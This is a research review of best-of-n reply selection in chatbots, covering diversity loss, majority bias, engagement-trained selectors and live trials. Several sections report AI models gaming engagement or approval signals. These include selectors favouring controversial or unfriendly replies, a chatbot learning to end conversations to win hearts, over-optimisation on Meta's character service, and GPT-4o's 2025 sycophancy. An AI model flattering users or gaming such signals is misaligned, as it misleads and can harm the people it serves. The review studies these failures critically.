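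The paper argues that this kind of diversity reflects what users experience. That is partly true for one person who asks many different questions, but the measure doesn't capture what happens when many people ask the same question. Two candidates are also too few to show much. The study's safety results are more encouraging. Choosing among two or four candidates reduced both unsafe replies and needless refusals for most of the watermarked models.

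The trend is clearer for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), researchers used several preference models to choose among drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The share of chosen replies with bold text or lists rose with the number of drafts. Preference models trained on data that favoured such formatting usually had a stronger effect. Replies on unrelated subjects can therefore look more alike even if their vocabulary stays varied.

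### What training can and cannot tell us

There is little direct evidence on repeat diversity. Most of the available measurements come from models trained towards high scores, and this training can change a model's replies much more than best-of-n can.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports NoveltyBench results on 400 prompts for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. Even with a diversity reward at its best setting, GRPO reduced the average number of different answers in ten replies from 4.33 to 3.19. Utility fell from 4.01 to 3.83, but a test that showed each user one reply would have measured only single-reply quality, which rose from 7.58 to 9.07.

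When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for KL divergence during training, to keep the model closer to the starting model, repeat diversity fell further and performance generally got worse. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a small divergence could still remove nearly all the variety. However, some kinds of training need not reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that models fine-tuned on examples can also end up more varied than the examples.

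### Why scores may favour the typical reply

The amount of variety lost by selecting replies by score depends on which replies score highest. Common replies may tend to win because of typicality bias, a preference among raters for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises evidence from the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tended to favour replies to which a base model assigned higher probability, even between replies matched for correctness. A preference model that predicted these raters' choices perfectly would have the same bias, and training it on more of their comparisons would not remove it.

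Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies can turn a small scoring bias into a large effect. Suppose 80% of replies are conventional and 20% are unusual, with the same average quality, and scores have a standard deviation of one point. If every conventional reply gets an extra half-point, about 62% of raters would prefer a conventional reply to an equally good unusual one. With 16 replies to choose from, the share of users who see an unusual one falls from 20% to about 9%. Without the extra half-point, it would stay at 20% however many replies were compared.

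Raters may be right to prefer a familiar reply. For someone who wants a safe choice of restaurant, familiarity may make a suggestion better. But each comparison concerns one user and two replies, so no rater sees that thousands of other people will get the same suggestion.

Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* that preference models match human ratings less well when replies are of similar quality and people disagree about them. Best-of-n still picks one of these replies, and if the preference model consistently ranks the same one first, every user gets that reply even though the choice is arbitrary.

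### When people want different replies

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study here of how such preferences vary. Its lead author is a different Kirk from the one behind the diversity experiments. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about how chatbots should behave. Most of the participants then held conversations with chatbots, for a total of 8,011 conversations across 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a sliding scale. They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two replies from it at each turn.

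Participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale of importance from 0 to 100, these qualities averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The answers were nearly normally distributed, so roughly one person in six rated this above 80 and one in six below 28. Participants also agreed little on the importance of creativity and diversity, so some users may not mind getting the same reply as everyone else.

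Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that these survey answers correlated only weakly with participants' choices in conversation. Participants' ratings differed less between two replies from the same model than between replies from different models. Best-of-n chooses among drafts from one model, so people may have less to disagree about than the survey suggests. The participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

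A single score can ignore a large minority completely. Suppose 60% of users prefer direct advice and 40% prefer a few questions first. The base model drafts each kind half the time. A preference model trained on everyone's choices gives direct advice a score 0.41 points higher, which correctly predicts the 60% preference. Best-of-n then shows direct advice whenever any candidate contains it:

| Selection | Majority gets its preferred kind | Minority gets its preferred kind | All users |
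|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best-of-4, one score for everyone | 94% | 6% | 59% |
| Best-of-16, one score for everyone | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 60% |
| Best-of-4, a score for each user | 94% | 94% | 94% |

When one score is used for everyone, choosing from 16 candidates instead of 4 hardly changes the average, but the minority loses the small benefit it still had. The preference model makes no errors here, so improving its accuracy would not help. Using a separate score for each user works far better, but the developer would need to know what each user prefers.

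*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for training, that reinforcement learning from human preferences strongly over-represents the majority. The trained model in this example would give direct advice 98% of the time, according to the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty with β set at 0.1.

### Ways to preserve variety

#### More varied drafts

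Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get different candidates. On NoveltyBench, *G2* (2025) found that a temperature of 1.3 added 0.61 different answers per ten replies. A higher temperature can lower quality, even when a preference model chooses among the candidates. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 summaries won fewer comparisons with candidates sampled at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.7.

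A developer can also ask for variety in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did with their chained prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model to write several replies at once and state a probability for each. The system then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for probabilities may not add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to ten answers, the original prompt scored about 44% for coverage and the plain request about 48%, with both Llama 8B and GPT-4o.

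Varied drafts make it more likely that a good reply is among the candidates. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that best-of-n can solve a problem with a checkable answer if just one candidate is correct, whereas a majority vote requires the correct answer to be the most common one. But even when the drafts vary, the replies users see may not. If the name Luna always scores highest, the system will still show Luna after ten unusual names are added to the candidates.

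#### Drawing in proportion to the score

Soft best-of-n doesn't always choose the highest-scoring candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, as n grows, the distribution of replies approaches the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(λ × score), with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

In the example of direct advice and questions, λ = 1 gives a 60:40 mixture when n is large, which matches the split in users' preferences. The minority gets the kind of reply it prefers 40% of the time instead of almost never. But only 52% of users overall get what they prefer, compared with 60% under best-of-16, because the system assigns the two kinds at random. At λ = 3, the system gives direct advice 77% of the time.

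An experiment in robot control suggests how much performance can be lost by relying too little on a useful but imperfect score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time without selection. Choosing among 75 candidate actions with moderate or strong reliance on the score raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared when reliance was very weak. A chatbot developer must also choose how much to rely on the score, though the experiment did not involve conversation.

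#### Training the base model for variety

Some training methods reward variety and quality together. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) teaches a model to imitate the most unusual of its high-scoring replies. On short stories, one version used 13.6% more distinct words than the original Llama model and scored 39.6% higher on quality. However, the researchers used the same preference model for training and for scoring quality. A best-of-n system could apply a similar rule without training by showing the most unusual candidate above a quality threshold.

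*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested a diversity reward on role-play conversations. A larger reward consistently increased variety, while role-play quality stayed about the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proposes Team-GRPO, which rewards the value of a whole set of replies. The model trained with it gave 4.56 different answers per ten replies and had a utility of 4.61, better than the original model on both measures. The scorer came from the same family as the preference model used in training, so the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to group and score the replies to 100 of the prompts.

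In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) train the base model for the selection step that follows. They worry that training on an average of conflicting aims produces a model whose responses are all compromises, which leaves little to choose from.

They illustrate this by representing each reply as a number y between 0 and 1. One score is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two always drafts 0.5 and gets 0.75 on both. If the system instead drafts two candidates and picks the one that does better on whichever score is wanted, then by their formula the model should spread its drafts evenly from 0 to 1. The better candidate then averages 0.83 on the chosen score.

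The researchers tested this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot model, with four candidate replies. They trained separate preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's comparisons, and varied the weight given to each aim. They used larger models to evaluate the results. Without selection, the new method did no better than ordinary training. With best-of-4 selection, it gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness at the same target KL divergence.

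The training objective selects for helpfulness in one case and for harmlessness in the other. The result is therefore evidence that one base model can work with two selection rules, not that a single reply became both more helpful and less harmful. A model trained this way may also draft more replies that are very helpful but unsafe, so a system that ranked its drafts only on helpfulness could do more harm than before. If every user gets replies chosen by the same score, users may still never see the extra variety among the drafts.

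Takakura and colleagues note that the method also works when the provider doesn't know what users want, as long as users choose among the replies themselves. In the earlier example, a chatbot that showed all four candidates would give 94% of users in each group the kind of reply they prefer, but each user would have to read four replies to find it.

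## Trials on live chat services

Users who see only one reply can't choose among the drafts, but a service can record what they do next, such as answering, leaving, asking for a different reply or coming back the following day. These records cost almost nothing to collect, and a developer can train a model on them to choose among drafts.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports randomised trials of this idea at Chai Research. Millions of people a day use the company's app to talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction.

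### The Chai trials

The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters selected one. Scoring the replies with such a small model added little to the computation needed to generate them.

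To train the selector, the researchers labelled the chatbot's past replies as good or bad according to what the user did next. They compared three rules:

- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, such as one or two.
- **No retry:** a reply is good if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different one.
- **Both:** a reply is good only if it passes both tests.

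If a user is annoyed by a character's reply, asks for another version and then chats for an hour, the first reply counts as good under the continuation rule but bad under the other two.

The company first ran short trials, in which it randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a selector and measured the average length of their conversations over 12 hours or more. Selectors that beat the previous best went on to a longer trial with new users, at least 10,000 in each group. In the main 30-day trial, separate groups of new users had one of three selectors or none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without selection:

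| What the selector predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retention is the share of users who were active on the 30th day after their first conversation. If 10% of users would have been active without selection, the third selector would have raised the share to about 13%.

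Choosing replies predicted to keep the user talking lengthened conversations more than six times as much as choosing replies the user was predicted not to retry, but raised retention only half as much. A reply can draw out one more message by ending on a cliffhanger or provoking the user, without giving them a reason to return next month. Asking for another reply is a more direct judgement of the one they got. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

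The continuation selector did best on both short-term measures, conversation length and requests for another reply, but had the lowest retention of the three, so those measures would have misled a developer. Chai could have made this mistake itself, because it gave a selector a 30-day trial only if the selector had lengthened conversations in a short one.

The retention figures have margins of about ±4.5 percentage points. If these are standard errors, the gap between the first two selectors is at least two standard errors, so the reversal is probably real. The gap between the second and third is too small to tell which was better.

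The 30.3% is also the best of three results, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. *SAGE* (2026) gives an example from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In eight rounds of live tests, each lasting about two days, the developers kept whichever set of chatbot instructions brought the most users back the next day. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%, but correcting for always picking the winner lowered the estimate to 13.2%. The exaggeration at Chai should be smaller because there were only three selectors to choose from.

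#### Other targets and another base model

Users also rated some replies from one to four stars. Selectors trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. One trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so a low rating was more informative than a high one. Avoiding bad replies may therefore matter more than finding the ones people like best.

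The selector also worked with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Without selection, Pygmalion's conversations were 16.4% longer than those of Chai's own version. Selection lengthened conversations by 37% for Chai's version and about 33% for Pygmalion, so it helped the more engaging base model almost as much.

#### What the trials left out

The trials by Irvine and colleagues are good evidence that selection can change what real users do, but they don't show whether it made the replies more useful. The researchers did not measure helpfulness, harm or diversity. They didn't ask users whether a conversation had helped them, check the chosen replies for dangerous advice, or test whether people who sent the same message got similar replies.

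The trial results also provide little information about the heaviest users. Half of the conversations on the app had ten or fewer messages, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could skew the average, so the researchers counted only conversations with up to 100 messages. If selecting replies lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 2,000, the results would leave it out.

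The company has a financial interest in long conversations because it limits people who don't pay to 70 messages a day, and those who talk longer have more reason to subscribe. The paper is also unfinished, with some results given as "X%" and a note asking for another line of discussion still in the text. Its abstract links conversations up to 70% longer with a rise in retention of more than 30%, but in the 30-day trial, the selector that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

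### The price of waiting for more drafts

Chai also tried more candidates. Compared with choosing from four replies, choosing from eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% and choosing from 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. Each doubling added about the same amount, roughly as expected if the scores were normally distributed. There was no sign of over-optimisation up to 16 candidates, but only in the sense that choosing from more replies kept lengthening conversations.

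The researchers then slowed the chatbot down on purpose. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. If longer delays kept shortening conversations at that rate, a little over two seconds would cancel the gain from going from four candidates to eight, and about four seconds would cancel the gain from going to 16. Chai stayed with four because of the delay and the computing cost.

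Drafting all n candidates at the same time avoids multiplying the wait by n, but the system still has to wait for the longest draft, and the longest of 16 is usually longer than the longest of four. On a busy server, some drafts also have to queue, so the same n can mean a longer wait at midday than at night.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* proposes adjusting the number of drafts to these conditions. The system drafts and scores one batch, then uses the time this took to predict the delay of a second batch. It drafts the second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the delay.

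Let u be the share of the base model's drafts that score below the best reply so far. The expected rise in u from N more drafts is

N / (N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) / (N + 1)

Suppose the best of the first four replies beats 80% of drafts. Four more would raise that by 6.6 percentage points on average. If the developer deducts 0.5 points for each draft and 1 point for each second of waiting, a second batch that takes two seconds has a deduction of 4 points, which is less than the expected gain, so the system drafts it. If the batch would take five seconds, the deduction is 7 points and the system stops. If the best reply already beats 95% of drafts, four more would add only about 0.5 points. The system then stops however fast the server is, because the drafts alone deduct 2 points.

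In practice, the system has to estimate u from the scores, which makes it less efficient. In simulations with no penalty for delay, the method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10% fewer drafts, but it would have needed 25% fewer if it had been given the exact value of u.

The savings were usually small once delay was counted along with the number of drafts. When delay depended partly on batch size, as the researchers expect on a typical server, the method reduced the weighted total of drafts and waiting time by 2.6%. The largest reported reduction was 28%, when delay was proportional to batch size and each second counted as much as 100 drafts. When delay didn't depend on batch size, the method saved almost nothing.

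The simulation involved no users and allowed batches of up to 320 drafts, so the benefit for a chatbot that starts with four drafts is uncertain. People would also wait longest when the first drafts were poor, because the chatbot would then generate a second batch.

### Signals that reward bad behaviour

A selector trained to keep people talking may learn to provoke them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested several engagement signals in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using records from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released to the public. The records contained 3.1 million chatbot messages and as many from users.

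For each signal, the researchers trained a model to predict how a user would respond, then used it to choose among 20 candidate chatbot replies. One model predicted whether the user would respond, which is the simplest version of Chai's continuation rule. Others predicted whether the user's response would be long, or whether it would be joyful or positive and have at least five words. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary chatbot, and GPT-3.5 classified the behaviour in the replies.

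| Signal used for selection | Lead over ordinary chatbot (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User responds positively | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User responds joyfully | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. Predicting whether the user would respond didn't produce chatbot replies that people liked better, and it raised the share of controversial ones from 17% to 24.5%. Predicting joy halved that share, and crowdworkers still preferred the results. The percentages suggest a sample of about 200 replies for each signal. If so, the drop from predicting joy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from predicting responses is less certain.

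Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could also discourage discussion of serious matters such as injustice.

The researchers selected replies to recorded conversations, so this was not a live trial. It does suggest how worse replies could make conversations longer, and Chai's measurements would not have shown this.

#### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has also used explicit approval from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. They then used this model's score, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. During training, the chatbot generated four candidate replies at a time and learned from the selected one.

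In a live test with three versions, giving the heart score a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%, or about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The automated helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Some of these replies ended conversations for no reason, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Rewarding continuation can have the opposite effect and encourage a chatbot to keep the user talking.

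The heart score also conflicted with safety. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the model learned to score some proper refusals too low. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, but this helped little, so they relied on the separate safety score instead.

#### Over-optimisation with real users

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe one of the clearest cases of over-optimisation on a live service. They developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained each new version partly on the highest-scoring of several replies to real users' messages, and then by reinforcement learning.

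Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of engagement by 2.9% among users who engaged with it. On messages from the live service, a preference model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second preference model, trained on data from internal testers, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning.

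Afterwards, the team aimed to keep the preference model's win rate below 65%. This limit wouldn't work for best-of-n, because even best-of-2 beats a single draft 67% of the time when scored by the same preference model that picked the reply. Comparing two preference models trained on different data would be easier to adopt, since a developer can do it before any user sees the replies.

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They found these predictions too biased to optimise directly with reinforcement learning. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and skipped it after a useful clarifying question. The team used the predictions only as additional scores for choosing training replies.

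### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI had a more public failure with user approval in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Although this was a change in training, selecting replies by a preference score can also favour replies that agree with the user.

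OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a small randomised test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when live tests looked good.

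OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Chai results support this change, because the selector that looked best in the short term had the lowest retention after a month. But a chatbot can satisfy users in the long term without benefiting them, since people may return to one that flatters them.

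These accounts from Meta and OpenAI describe scoring replies to train a model. They don't specify whether the live services also draft several replies to each message and show the best, so they are evidence more about what the scores should target than about selecting replies. In November 2026, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* still cited Chai's 2023 paper as an example of best-of-n in a deployed application.

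### Whether longer use helps people

Developers of different services interpret a user stopping after one answer in opposite ways. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a live trial of a newly trained model for AI search on the social platform RedNote. Users rephrased their questions less often, which the researchers took as a sign that one answer had been enough. Under Chai's continuation rule, an answer that ended the conversation would have counted as bad.

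The best evidence on longer use comes from studies that followed people for weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

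However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Still, a feature that makes people talk longer doesn't necessarily make them lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, and people given an expressive voice version talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. They were also slightly less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time, although this advantage faded with heavy use.

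*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial more directly relevant to what a selector should reward. The researchers made five versions of one Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

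On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People never found the warmer versions more helpful overall, and warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. But it made them sadder when conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship.

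Raters usually judge replies after a single encounter, when warmth is most appealing. A preference model trained on their choices could therefore select warm replies that users like less and less, even if it predicts first impressions perfectly.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those with less in-person contact reported lower well-being.

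The associations were small. The study measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. More than 60% of the original participants had dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better emotional health than those without one. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

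These experiments compare using a companion with doing something else, so they don't test whether people benefit when a selector makes their conversations a quarter longer. A service could find out by randomly assigning users to selectors, as Chai did, and asking them a month later how lonely they felt and how much time they had spent with friends.
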